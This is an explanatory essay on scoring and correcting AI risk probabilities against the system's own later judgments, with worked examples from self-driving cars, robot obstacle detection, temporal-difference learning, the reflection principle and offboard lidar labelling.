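# Calibrating an AI System's Risk Estimates Against Its Own Later Judgments

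## What it means to score a prediction against a later judgment

Many AI systems estimate probabilities before they have enough information to be sure. A driving system might estimate how likely a distant shape is to be a pedestrian, and a software agent might estimate its chance of failing at a task. Often the same system has much better information shortly afterward. It can then score the early estimate against its later judgment and use the scores to correct future estimates. The advantage is that nobody has to label the data. A car passes thousands of shapes in a day, and paying people to identify each one from the recording would cost far more than using the system's own judgment from closer up.

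Suppose a self-driving car detects a shape 80 metres away and records a 30% chance that it is a pedestrian. At 20 metres, the shape fills about sixteen times as much of the camera image, and the car can tell whether it is a pedestrian. The 30% is the early prediction, and the verdict at 20 metres is the later judgment. The outcome is what the shape actually was, which the car may never be able to confirm. An early prediction is resolved when a later judgment or an outcome becomes available to score it against.

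The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the early prediction. The car stores the 30% together with the time, the place and whatever else it will need to find the shape again. It does this before the better view arrives and leaves the number alone afterwards.
2. Match it to the later view. The car works out which nearby object is the shape it stored. Some shapes turn a corner or vanish behind a van, and their predictions stay unresolved.
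3. Score it. The car compares the 30% with the verdict at 20 metres, coded 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else. The verdict can replace the truth only if its errors average out among shapes that looked alike at 80 metres.
4. Correct future predictions. Once many 30% predictions have resolved, the car checks how many of those shapes were pedestrians and adjusts what it states for the next one.
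5. Repeat, because streets, weather and the car's own software all change.

A single score gives almost no information about calibration. If a system gives a shape a 30% chance of being a pedestrian and it turns out to be one, the forecast was not necessarily a mistake, because three in ten shapes given that forecast should turn out to be pedestrians.

*Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (Kuleshov and Ermon, 2017) describes a similar loop. A forecaster states a probability, a second algorithm adjusts it, the label arrives, and both update. The adjusting algorithm sorts forecasts into intervals and runs a separate corrector in each. Kuleshov and Ermon proved that in the long run this keeps the probabilities close to the observed frequencies, with little loss of accuracy, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. But their method relies on true labels that arrive before the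 next forecast, while the car's labels are its own later judgments, which arrive seconds late and only for some shapes. Using such labels for risk raises four difficulties: the system's confidence can drift as it learns from itself, the later judgment can be biased, many predictions never resolve, and the most serious harms are too rare to score.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

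A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so that about 30% of the cases it puts at 30% turn out true. If the car gives each of 1,000 shapes a 30% chance of being a pedestrian and 420 of them turn out to be pedestrians, its estimate is 12 percentage points too low.

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. Each of the 420 pedestrians contributes (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 and each of the 580 other shapes contributes 0.30² = 0.09, so the car scores

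0.42 × 0.49 + 0.58 × 0.09 = 0.258.

If it had stated 0.42 every time, it would have scored

0.42 × 0.58² + 0.58 × 0.42² = 0.2436.

In general, when a system states a probability of q for a group of cases and a fraction p of them turn out true, its Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong frequency. Here it is 0.12² = 0.0144, which is the difference between the two scores. The second term does not depend on what the system states.

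Since the first term is smallest at q = p, a forecaster does best by stating what it believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked that nobody could "game" his score. Other reasonable-looking scores are easy to game, such as the average absolute difference. Under that score, stating 0.42 for each of the thousand shapes gives an average penalty of 0.487, while stating 0 gives only 0.42. A car that corrected itself by this measure would learn to estimate a probability of 0 that any given shape is a pedestrian. Kuleshov and Ermon use a counterexample of this kind to show that no algorithm can guarantee calibration without losing accuracy when the score is not proper.

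Calibration alone is a weak test. A car that states 42% for all 1,000 shapes is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish pedestrians from postboxes. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank true cases above false ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it gives them. Meteorologists call this "resolution", in a different sense of the word. Suppose a second car gives 74% to 500 of the shapes, of which 370 are pedestrians, and 10% to the other 500, of which 50 are. It is just as well calibrated but discriminates better, and its Brier score is 0.1412.

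*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reviews the standard way of splitting the score into these parts, which is miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on how common the event is. For the second car, that makes 0 − 0.1024 + 0.2436. Resin also shows that a correction can reduce miscalibration while making the predictions worse overall. Gupta and Ramdas had earlier rated one correction method the best for a set of image classifiers, based on a measure of calibration error. Resin rescored seven such classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the method cut the miscalibration term by more than 90%, but it also lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score.

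The usual measure of calibration error in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) describes the common method, which sorts predictions into bins of similar probability, takes the gap between average prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the cases. Suppose the first car also gave another 4,000 shapes a 5% chance of being pedestrians, and 200 of them were. That bin has no gap, so the ECE over all 5,000 shapes is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024. This looks reassuring, but the gap is still 0.12 for the 1,000 shapes the car was least sure of.

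Pooling can also hide poor calibration within individual benchmarks. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a model called Jev as a detector of alignment failures in other AI systems. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.047 across all benchmarks combined, but the median within single benchmarks is 0.168, compared with 0.074 for a perfectly calibrated model on the same amount of data. Jev ranks cases well. On the median benchmark, it would place a random true case above a random false one about 90% of the time. But its average probability differs from the actual failure rate by a median of 12.5 percentage points.

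Recalibration maps a system's stated probabilities to better-calibrated ones. For the car, it could be a lookup table with the entry "30% becomes 42%". Such a table can correct a constant error, and it leaves the ranking unchanged as long as it preserves the order of the probabilities. It does little for a problem like Jev's, where the pooled figures already look nearly right. If the car gives equal numbers of shapes at dusk and at noon a 30% chance of being pedestrians, and 60% of the dusk shapes and 24% of the noon shapes are pedestrians, then the corrected figure of 42% is right on average but too low at dusk and too high at noon.

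### Outcomes, better sensors and second opinions

Step three needs something to score against, and there are three candidates. They differ in how far they are independent of the early prediction.

An outcome in the world is the most independent standard for scoring a prediction. If an agent gives itself an 80% chance of passing a set of software tests, its opinion has no influence on the result unless it can tamper with the tests. A self-driving car rarely gets such a clear result to score its risk estimates against.

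The later judgment can also come from a better sensor. *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (Nava, Guzzi and colleagues, 2018) describes a small wheeled robot that learned to spot obstacles by camera. Its infrared proximity sensors detect obstacles more directly, but only within about 5 to 10 centimetres. If the robot's record of its own movement shows that it drove 10 centimetres straight ahead after taking a picture, the infrared reading at the new position becomes the label for "obstacle 10 centimetres ahead" in the old picture. Infrared sensors make mistakes too, since their range varies with an object's colour and size, but the comparison is useful because those mistakes don't come from the camera's neural network misreading the picture.

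The car's judgment at 20 metres belongs to the third kind, a later judgment by the same model. The image is new, but the network was trained on the same data, with the same gaps, so whatever misled it at 80 metres may mislead it again at 20. The second and third kinds can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, among the possible uses of their method, Nava and colleagues list a drone whose "short-range sensor" is a window detector running on images from its own camera.

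A system's later judgment can be as wrong as the prediction it is used to score, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the software of an Uber test vehicle classified a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. At 3.9 seconds, when she was about 74 metres away, the label was again "vehicle". It then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", the label for unknown objects, before changing to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. The label was never "pedestrian" in the board's timeline. The timeline doesn't give probabilities, but if the system had stored a 2% chance of "pedestrian" at 74 metres, that prediction would have scored very well against the system's own last label.

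Hanada and Futami study human annotators who make mistakes, and find that the errors bias measured calibration however many examples one collects. Their correction for this bias assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the chance of a labelling error does not depend on the prediction. That might hold for a second annotator who never saw the prediction, but it probably doesn't hold for a network reviewing a case it has already scored, because the features that made the early probability too low are often still present when it reviews the case.

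### When a wrong probability changes what the system does

So far the car has only estimated what a shape is. A risk estimate concerns harm, and usually its severity. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines it similarly. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to classifiers by multiplying the loss under each possible answer by the probability of that answer, then adding the results. Any error in the probabilities therefore carries over into the risk estimate. In the paper's image-classification experiments, networks with better probability estimates also gave better estimates of expected loss.

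Systems act on such estimates by comparing them with a threshold. Suppose the car can ease off at 80 metres or hold its speed. Easing off for a postbox is a false alarm, with a penalty of one for the delay. Holding speed towards a pedestrian is a miss, with a penalty of two for the hard stop later. To minimise the expected penalty, the car should ease off when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds the false-alarm penalty divided by the sum of the two penalties, which here is one third. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to cybersecurity alerts. At an estimate of 30%, the car holds its speed for all 1,000 shapes and the total penalty is 840, whereas at 42% it eases off for all of them and the total is 580.

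The size of an error matters less than where it falls relative to the decision threshold. If only 50 of the shapes had been pedestrians, the car's 30% estimate would have been off by 25 points instead of 12, but holding speed would still have been the right choice. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) argues that, for models that predict hazards, the average error in the probabilities does not determine how bad the resulting decisions are. A low ECE therefore gives little assurance if the remaining error is near the threshold.

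*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures the harm from poor calibration in a setting where a model either acts on its own or sends the item to a human reviewer, and a wrong action counts as a loss of ten reviews. The model should therefore act only when it is more than 90% confident that the action is right. For one badly calibrated model, following that rule led to a loss of 0.99 reviews per item, about the same as having people review everything. A simple recalibration, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme together, reduced the loss only to 0.79. A well-calibrated model in the same test had a loss of 0.248 without any recalibration.

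For a language model, the corresponding choice is whether to answer or decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold for this choice in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error loses L points, the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. A model whose stated confidence is 80% but whose accuracy is 60% will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

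The Uber software in the Tempe crash was designed to wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency. Uber told the NTSB it had added this delay out of concern about false alarms. On the night of the crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact.

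## When a later judgment can stand in for the truth

A short derivation shows why later judgments can replace outcomes only if their errors average to zero among cases that looked alike at the start.

### The scoring identity

Suppose the car gives a shape a probability q of being a pedestrian at 80 metres and a probability p' at 20 metres. If p' is correct, then with probability p' the shape is a pedestrian and the early prediction gets a Brier score of (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p' it is something else and the prediction gets q². The expected score is

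p'(1 − q)² + (1 − p')q² = (q − p')² + p'(1 − p').

Both sides expand to q² − 2qp' + p'. The right-hand side is the earlier formula for a group of cases, with p' in place of the observed frequency, so its second term is now the uncertainty that remains at 20 metres.

If the car knew p' in advance, it would simply state it. But many shapes look alike from 80 metres and get different values of p' closer up. If m is the average of those values, then the average of (q − p')² is

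(q − m)² + the variance of p'.

The variance doesn't depend on q, so the best early prediction is m, the expected later judgment. The car should output p, the share of those shapes that really are pedestrians. Training on later judgments therefore produces the right number only if m equals p. In statistical terms, the later judgment must be unbiased given the information the car had early.

The later judgment's errors can cancel over all the data and still bias the early estimates. Suppose the judgment at 20 metres runs 5 points high at noon and 5 points low at dusk, with equal numbers of shapes at each. The average over the whole day is right. But the car can distinguish noon from dusk, so it will learn early estimates that are 5 points too high at noon and 5 points too low at dusk.

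### Less noise, but a flattering score

Suppose that for one kind of shape the later judgment is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, and that both are well calibrated. The early prediction should then be 0.5. A car that learned from true outcomes would average ones and zeros, which have a variance of 0.25. The later judgments are always 0.4 away from 0.5, so their variance is only 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is 0.9 × 0.1, the variance in the outcome that remains at 20 metres. As a result, 64 later judgments estimate the average as precisely as 100 outcomes.

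Leaving out the same 0.09 makes the car's early predictions look more accurate than they are. If the car states 0.5, its true Brier score is 0.25, but its mean squared error against its own later judgments is 0.16. A car with worse close-range vision, whose later judgments were 0.6 and 0.4 and also well calibrated, would have an error of only 0.01, even though its early predictions were no more accurate. Developers can recover the true score by adding back p'(1 − p') for each shape, but only if the later judgments are calibrated.

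Rounding the later judgment to yes or no is not a safe way around this. Suppose the later judgment is 0.9 for 20% of the shapes and 0.1 for the other 80%. The share of pedestrians is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. A car that rounded these judgments to 1 and 0 would learn to estimate 20%.

Now suppose the later judgment is 0.05 too low, so that it is 0.85 or 0.05 with equal chance. The early prediction with the smallest expected squared error is then 0.45, so the car learns to predict 0.05 too low as well. The correct prediction of 0.5 has a slightly larger error, 0.1625 instead of 0.16. More data reduces the noise but not the bias. After n shapes, the expected squared error of the learned average is 0.25/n if the car used outcomes and 0.16/n + 0.0025 if it used these later judgments. The two are equal at 36 shapes, so the biased judgments give a smaller error below that number, and outcomes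 give a smaller error above it, if the car can get them.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

For an ideal reasoner, m always equals p. If an agent knew that tomorrow's evidence would raise its estimate from 30% to 40%, it would already have reason to say 40%. More generally, the average of the probabilities it might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely it is to hold each one, must equal the probability it holds today. Mathematicians call a sequence like this, where the expected next value always equals the current value, a martingale.

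The direction of a revision can still be predictable. An agent that estimates a risk at 30% may have a three-in-four chance of revising up to 36% and a one-in-four chance of revising down to 12%. It will probably revise up, but its expected later estimate is 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 12% = 30%. Counting how often estimates rise and fall is therefore a poor test of the property. The test has to average the revisions, with rises counted as positive and falls as negative.

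The property also limits how often large revisions can happen. An agent at 10% can't give itself more than a one-in-five chance of being at 50% tomorrow, because a higher chance would put the average of tomorrow's possible estimates above 10%. Repeated swings are limited too. Successive revisions of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up, and the total can't exceed q(1 − q) for an agent that starts at q. For an agent that starts at 20%, the limit is 0.16. One swing from 20% to 60% reaches that limit, and the swing back brings the total to 0.32. If a car's estimates regularly did this, its developers could tell from the logs that something was wrong, without knowing what any of the shapes were. The Martingale Score, a test for language models, is based on the same property.

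Passing such a test doesn't show that the probabilities are right. If the car's estimates are 10 points too low at both distances, its revisions still average zero.

### When to defer to a later self

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition as a rule of rational belief. Under his reflection principle, if you suppose that tomorrow you will give a claim A the probability r, then on that supposition your probability for A today should also be r:

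P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = r) = r.

This amounts to treating your later self as an expert. It is stronger than the martingale property because it must hold for each value of r, not only on average.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that tomorrow you will be 90% sure of A. You also think A is only 50% likely even if that happens. Today a bookmaker gives you 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true, and the sale is void unless you are 90% sure tomorrow. If you are, she sells the ticket back to you for 90 cents, and you have lost 40 cents. She also sells you, for 20 cents, a second ticket that pays 40 cents if you become 90% sure. Each price looks fair to you at the time, but you lose 20 cents whatever happens.

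*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that this reasoning depends on doubtful assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, an agent can violate reflection and still avoid a sure loss, as long as it obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditionalization. Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule, which sets the new probability equal to the old one conditional on the evidence. An agent that updates in some other way remains open to a sure loss.

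The best-known objections to Reflection are counterexamples. In one by David Christensen (1991), you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires that, supposing you will have that confidence, you now give yourself a 99% chance of being able to fly. In one by William Talbott (1991), you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you eat spaghetti at about 10% of dinners. Your later probability that you had spaghetti tonight will be 10%, but it would be absurd to adopt that figure while you are eating the spaghetti.

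van Fraassen (1995) compared his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw a period of dysfunction when he would hear the Sirens. He answered with a more general treatment that didn't rely on Dutch books.

Both kinds of failure can occur in an AI system. The drugged self has new experience but processes it badly, as a car would if glare confused its vision network at 20 metres but not at 80. The forgetful self has lost evidence, as a software agent might if, near the end of a long task, it no longer had access to the error message that led it to estimate a 20% chance of success. If it then estimated 70%, it would be doing so because it knew less, and correcting the 20% towards the 70% would be a mistake.

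So a system should defer to its later judgment when that judgment uses everything the early one used, adds true information and processes it properly. If a system were certain that all this would hold, reflection would follow from the laws of probability, but no real system can be certain of it. A system can still use a later judgment if it knows the judgment's error and corrects for it, but measuring that error requires some cases with known outcomes.

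Scoring early predictions requires less than full reflection. In an example by Patrick Maher (1992), you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely of whatever he says. Suppose he guesses when he doesn't know. Then if he convinces you of heads, you will be 100% sure of heads when the probability is only 95%, so reflection fails. But he is equally likely to convince you of tails, so your expected later probability of heads is 50%, which is correct. A system trained on later judgments like these would learn the right early prediction, because overconfidence in one direction cancels overconfidence in the other. In the rounding example, the overconfidence didn't cancel, because four times as many shapes ended near 0 as near 1.

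### Temporal-difference learning

Machine learning has used later predictions as training targets since at least 1959, when Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that adjusted its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next. The technique is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first proofs that it can converge to the correct predictions.

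Sutton's introductory example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he says 50%, and on Tuesday he says 75%. The conventional way to learn is to wait for Saturday and compare every forecast with the weather. A TD method compares Monday's forecast with Tuesday's and raises its prediction for days like Monday straight away. In its simplest form, the rule is

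P(Monday) ← P(Monday) + α × [P(Tuesday) − P(Monday)],

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.1, the prediction for days like Monday rises from 50% to 52.5%. On Friday there is no later forecast to use, and the target is Saturday's actual weather, coded 1 for rain and 0 for none.

The difference between Monday's forecast and Saturday's weather is the sum of the daily changes in between. If each change adjusts all the earlier forecasts equally, the total adjustment over the week is the same as in conventional learning. Sutton called this version TD(1). In TD(0), the rule above, each change adjusts only the forecast just before it. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly a change affects forecasts further back.

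A later forecast can be a better target than the event itself. Sutton gives the example of a board-game player who reaches a new position. It leads to a familiar position that loses 90% of the time, but this time the player gets lucky and wins. A method that learned only from results would rate the new position as a winning one, whereas TD learning would rate it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

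Sutton also shows how this can fail. Suppose the familiar position usually loses but always wins when the player has come through the new one. The evaluation of the familiar position doesn't depend on how the player got there, so TD learning will wrongly rate the new position as bad. This is Talbott's problem in another form, because the later judgment has lost information that the early one had.

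Sutton tested the methods on a random walk along a row of five positions. Each walk started in the middle and moved left or right with equal chance until it left the row at one end. The task was to estimate, from each position, the probability of leaving on the right. The correct answers are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. In his first experiment, each method went through a set repeatedly until its estimates settled. TD(0) had the smallest average error, and learning from outcomes alone had the largest.

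Learning from outcomes gives the best possible fit to the ten results in the training set, but it also fits the luck in them. Sutton proved that TD(0) instead converges to the predictions of the most likely model of the process that produced the walks. When each method was trained on its walks only once, the best value of λ was about 0.3, because TD(0) carries the result of a walk back only one step at a time. Every version with λ below 1 still did better than learning from outcomes alone.

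The drawback is bias early in training, when tomorrow's forecast may itself be poor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the variance of the target is low throughout, and the bias shrinks as the predictions improve. But some noise remains. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) shows that the variance of learning from full outcomes is a sum of contributions from successive stretches of the path, and that an upper bound on the variance of TD learning builds up in a similar way. Errors in the later estimates pass back to the earlier ones.

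Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, analysed processes with a finite number of states and found that the reduction in mean squared error can be "enormous or nonexistent", depending on how much paths from different starting points pass through the same states. For the car, many kinds of distant shape might lead to the same few close-up views. Its judgment of each close-up view would then draw on experience with all of them, which makes it less noisy than a single outcome. If every distant view led to its own close-up views, the later judgment would rest on the same few cases as the early one, and the reduction from 100 cases to 64 would disappear.

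### Agreement without accuracy

Sutton's convergence proof covers sequences that end in an outcome. Without Saturday's weather, nothing checks the forecasts against what happened. A forecaster who says 50% every day from Monday to Friday has no daily change to learn from, so he will keep saying 50% whether he lives in a desert or a rainforest. The same is true of any other constant forecast. If the car's estimate were 10% at both distances for the 1,000 shapes of which 420 are pedestrians, its error against its own later judgment would be zero. Its true Brier score would be 0.346, worse than the 0.25 it would get by estimating 50% every time.

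A system can also drift into this state if its developers train it to make the two estimates agree, because the network can close the gap by ignoring the close-up view. Sutton's rule reduces this danger because it moves the earlier prediction towards the later one, not the reverse. But if one network produces both predictions, adjusting the earlier one can also shift the later one.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, finds a similar flaw in a measure for human forecasters. The measure compares a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score she expects if she believes her own probability q, which is q(1 − q). If the true probability is p, the average difference between the two scores is (2q − 1)(q − p). This is zero when q equals p, but also when q is 0.5, so someone who answers 50% to every question gets exactly the 0.25 she expects.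 In the post's simulations, the comparison detected overconfidence because overconfident forecasters scored worse than they expected. But it needs real outcomes, and a forecaster whose reward depended on it could game it.

Agreement from a different judge is better evidence than agreement from the same one. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, rated human forecasters by comparing their predictions with those of other forecasters, without using any outcomes. For each question, they then combined the predictions of the top-rated tenth of forecasters, or the top ten if that was more. Across 14 sets of forecasts, the combined predictions were more accurate than those from four existing ways of combining predictions. This kind of rating can work because different people make partly different mistakes, while two judgments by the same network may share most of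 their mistakes.

The series of comparisons therefore has to end with an actual outcome. The car could score its 80-metre estimates against its 20-metre estimates, and those against its 5-metre estimates, as long as the 5-metre estimates are checked against something independent, such as human labels for a small share of the shapes. Biases add up across these comparisons. If the 5-metre estimates are 2 points too low and each of the two comparisons adds another 2 points of bias in the same direction, the 80-metre estimates end up 6 points too low.

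### The limits of calibration as a standard

Even with true outcomes, calibration is a limited standard. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster, one who obeys the laws of probability, expects to be well calibrated. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that this makes long-run calibration useless for choosing between coherent forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go. Each is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run, however much their opinions differ. By the same reasoning, an AI system's confidence in its own calibration is no evidence that the system is calibrated.

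Seidenfeld argued that, in the short run, a calibration score gives forecasters a reason to hedge. They can improve their score by ignoring what they know about each case and stating the frequency in a larger, more predictable group. Suppose an agent faces 20 tasks and correctly believes it has a 90% chance of success on ten of them and a 10% chance on the others. If it states those figures, its expected calibration error will average about 0.070 because of chance variation within each group of ten. If it says 50% for all 20, the average error falls to about 0.050 because chance variation evens out more over the larger group. Developers who selected agents by this measure, on batches of this size, would tend to prefer the one that hides what it knows. Under the Brier score, the honest agent does better, with an expected score of 0.09 against 0.25 for the hedger.

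## How robots and cars label distant sightings with closer ones

As a robot moves towards an object, it can label its earlier camera images with what a more reliable sensor detects up close. Roboticists call this self-supervised learning, because the robot produces its own labels. Most of the research uses the labels to train robots to recognise distant things better. A smaller part uses them to estimate how wrong the robot is likely to be, which is more relevant to risk estimates.

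### A robot that labels its own images

The clearest example is a small wheeled robot that Nava and colleagues trained to spot obstacles. It has a forward-facing camera and five infrared sensors that detect obstacles only at close range. From a single image, a neural network predicts whether each sensor would detect an obstacle if the robot drove straight ahead by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 30 centimetres. The 31 distances and five sensors give 155 yes-or-no predictions for each image.

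To collect data, the robot drives forward until one of the sensors detects an obstacle. It then faces five directions in turn, up to 30 degrees to either side, and in each it backs up 30 centimetres and drives forward again. This gives the robot views of the obstacle from many distances and angles, and takes it through the positions for which it needs labels. Then it turns away in a random direction and looks for another obstacle. The robot did this unattended in ten settings, indoors and outdoors, with different floors and obstacles. The recordings totalled 90 minutes and yielded about 50,000 training examples.

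The labels depend on the robot's record of its own movement. For each image and each of the 31 distances, software finds the moment when the robot came closest to the position at that distance. If it came close enough, the infrared readings from that moment become the labels. Otherwise the labels stay unknown. A reading can be older than the image it labels, because the robot often backs away from an obstacle it has just detected. This doesn't affect the network, which receives only the image.

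Training must not treat an unknown label as "no obstacle", so the software multiplies each prediction's error by 1 if the label is known and by 0 if it isn't. This technique, called masking, stops unknown labels from affecting what the network learns. For known labels, the error is the squared difference between the network's output and the label, which is the Brier score. The network minimizes this error by outputting accurate probabilities, at least for cases with labels.

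The labelled images aren't a random sample, because the robot stops when it detects an obstacle and never reaches the positions behind it. Labels for 25 centimetres ahead therefore come mostly from images in which the way was clear at shorter distances. The network learns how common obstacles are at that distance when the robot can reach it, which may differ from how common they are overall.

Nava and colleagues trained the network on eight of the settings and tested it on the other two. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with an obstacle above a random case without one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has 0.5. The network's AUC generally falls with distance. It drops to 0.5 beyond 28 centimetres, because obstacles that far ahead lie above the top edge of the image. It is also slightly lower at 0 to 2 centimetres than at 4 to 8, because a very close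 obstacle can fill the view and hide the floor. The AUC measures discrimination, and the researchers didn't measure calibration.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot predicted whether the floor was light or dark at 289 points around it. A sensor under the robot provided the labels by detecting the floor's colour as the robot drove. The network learned to predict the colour even at some points that none of the robot's three cameras could see, such as those up to two metres behind it. The light and dark patches were large, so the colour of the visible floor was evidence about the unseen floor nearby.

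### Earlier near-to-far systems

The idea of using nearby ground to interpret distant ground is older. In 2006, Dahlkamp and colleagues described a desert-driving car that scanned the strip just ahead of it with a laser. Software used differences in height to separate drivable ground from obstacles, and the car learned what the road looked like on camera. In 2009, Hadsell and colleagues used a pair of cameras to measure depth, sorted the terrain into five classes and trained a network to recognise each class by its appearance. Nava and colleagues point out that both systems took their labels at the same moment as the image. Both relied on a road looking much the same far away as it does close up, rather than on a later judgment.

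Other robots waited for physical contact before labelling an image. Some learned to classify terrain by matching the image of a patch of ground with the vibration they measured when they drove over it. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017) describes a drone that labelled the images from around the time of each crash as "obstacle nearby" and the rest as clear. A crash is a physical outcome, so the drone's own judgment can't bias the label much, but collecting labels this way can damage the drone.

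Outcomes can also be slow to collect. Pinto and Gupta's robot arm predicted its probability of grasping an object at each of several angles, and a force sensor detected whether the grasp had worked. The robot needed 700 hours to make 50,000 attempts. The infrared robot collected about as many examples in an hour and a half because it labeled images continuously as it drove.

### Labelling a drive after it has ended

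A car on the road has to recognise a distant object from the sensor data it has so far. Software that labels the recording afterwards can use the whole drive, including moments when the same object was much closer. Engineers call this offboard labelling.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe a system that the self-driving company Waymo developed for this. It uses lidar, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points ten times a second. The software draws a box around each object in each frame, links the boxes that seem to belong to the same object, and collects all the points inside those boxes over the whole recording. If the object is standing still, the software merges the points into one dense cloud, fits a single box to it and copies that box into every frame. A parked car that was only a handful of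 points in the distance thus gets a box based on the closer views. For a moving object, the software adjusts the box in each frame using the frames before and after it.

Using points from the whole recording instead of a single frame raised the share of boxes that the final stage placed accurately from 78.1% to 82.3% for stationary vehicles and from 80.7% to 85.7% for moving ones. A box counted as accurate if its overlap with the reference box was more than 70% of the volume that the two boxes filled together.

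Qi and colleagues also compared the software with people. They had three experienced labellers relabel five recordings of about 20 seconds each, and scored the people and the software against the dataset's published labels. They used average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects and ranks its correct boxes above its false alarms. On vehicles, the people scored 86.5 and the software 85.4. *DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later improved both the linking and the adjustment of the boxes, and scored 90.2 on the same recordings. When a box needed an 80% overlap with the published one to count, DetZero scored 67.6 and the people 60.5.

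This evidence is weaker than it may seem, partly because it covers only vehicles and about 100 seconds of driving. The human labellers gave no confidence ratings, so both studies ranked the labellers' boxes by the number of lidar points inside, which may have lowered the labellers' scores. It is also unclear whether the labellers worked from as many frames as the published labels drew on. Ma and colleagues write that the labellers used single frames while the published labels drew on several, which would have put the labellers at a disadvantage, but Qi and colleagues write that the labellers followed the same procedure as the published labels.

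### DetZero's missing pedestrians

Offboard labels can replace most human labels when training a detector for use on the road. Ma and colleagues trained their software on 10% of the recordings and had it label the other 90%. A simpler detector trained only on those labels scored 74.1 for vehicles and 78.6 for pedestrians, while one trained on human labels for all the recordings scored 75.4 and 77.5.

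But the software's labels include fewer pedestrians than the human ones, and Ma and colleagues found that the missing pedestrians include hard cases far from the car. They counted the boxes in the 90% of recordings that the software had labelled. For pedestrians with at least five lidar points, the software matched 1.29 million of the 1.54 million human boxes, leaving 16% without a match. For those with fewer than five points, it matched 0.16 million of 0.30 million, leaving almost half without a match. About two thirds of vehicles with fewer than five points also had no match. The software may have put boxes on some of these objects that were too inaccurate to count as matches.

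Ma and colleagues attribute the good pedestrian score partly to these gaps. A detector that isn't trained to detect the hardest cases gives fewer false alarms, which raises its average precision. Average precision depends only on the order of the detector's scores, so it can't show whether a stated 30% should have been 42%.

The gaps are a serious problem for a car that uses such labels to correct its risk estimates. Of the 1,000 distant shapes that the car gave a 30% chance of being a pedestrian, 420 were pedestrians. If the labels missed pedestrians at the same rate as DetZero's did for the faintest ones, only about 224 of the 420 would have a label. The car would then lower its estimate from 30% to about 22%, when the correct figure is 42%.

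More frames can't fix every error of this kind. If the detector can't recognise an object at any distance, a closer view of it produces no label. The failures that Qi and colleagues show include pedestrians in unusual poses, such as sitting.

### Learning how uncertain to be

All these systems use later evidence to improve their predictions. A robot can instead leave its perception unchanged and learn to predict how large its perception errors will be. To learn this, it needs a record of how much its early estimates differed from its later ones. If it predicts these errors well, it can slow down or ask for help when its perception is likely to fail.

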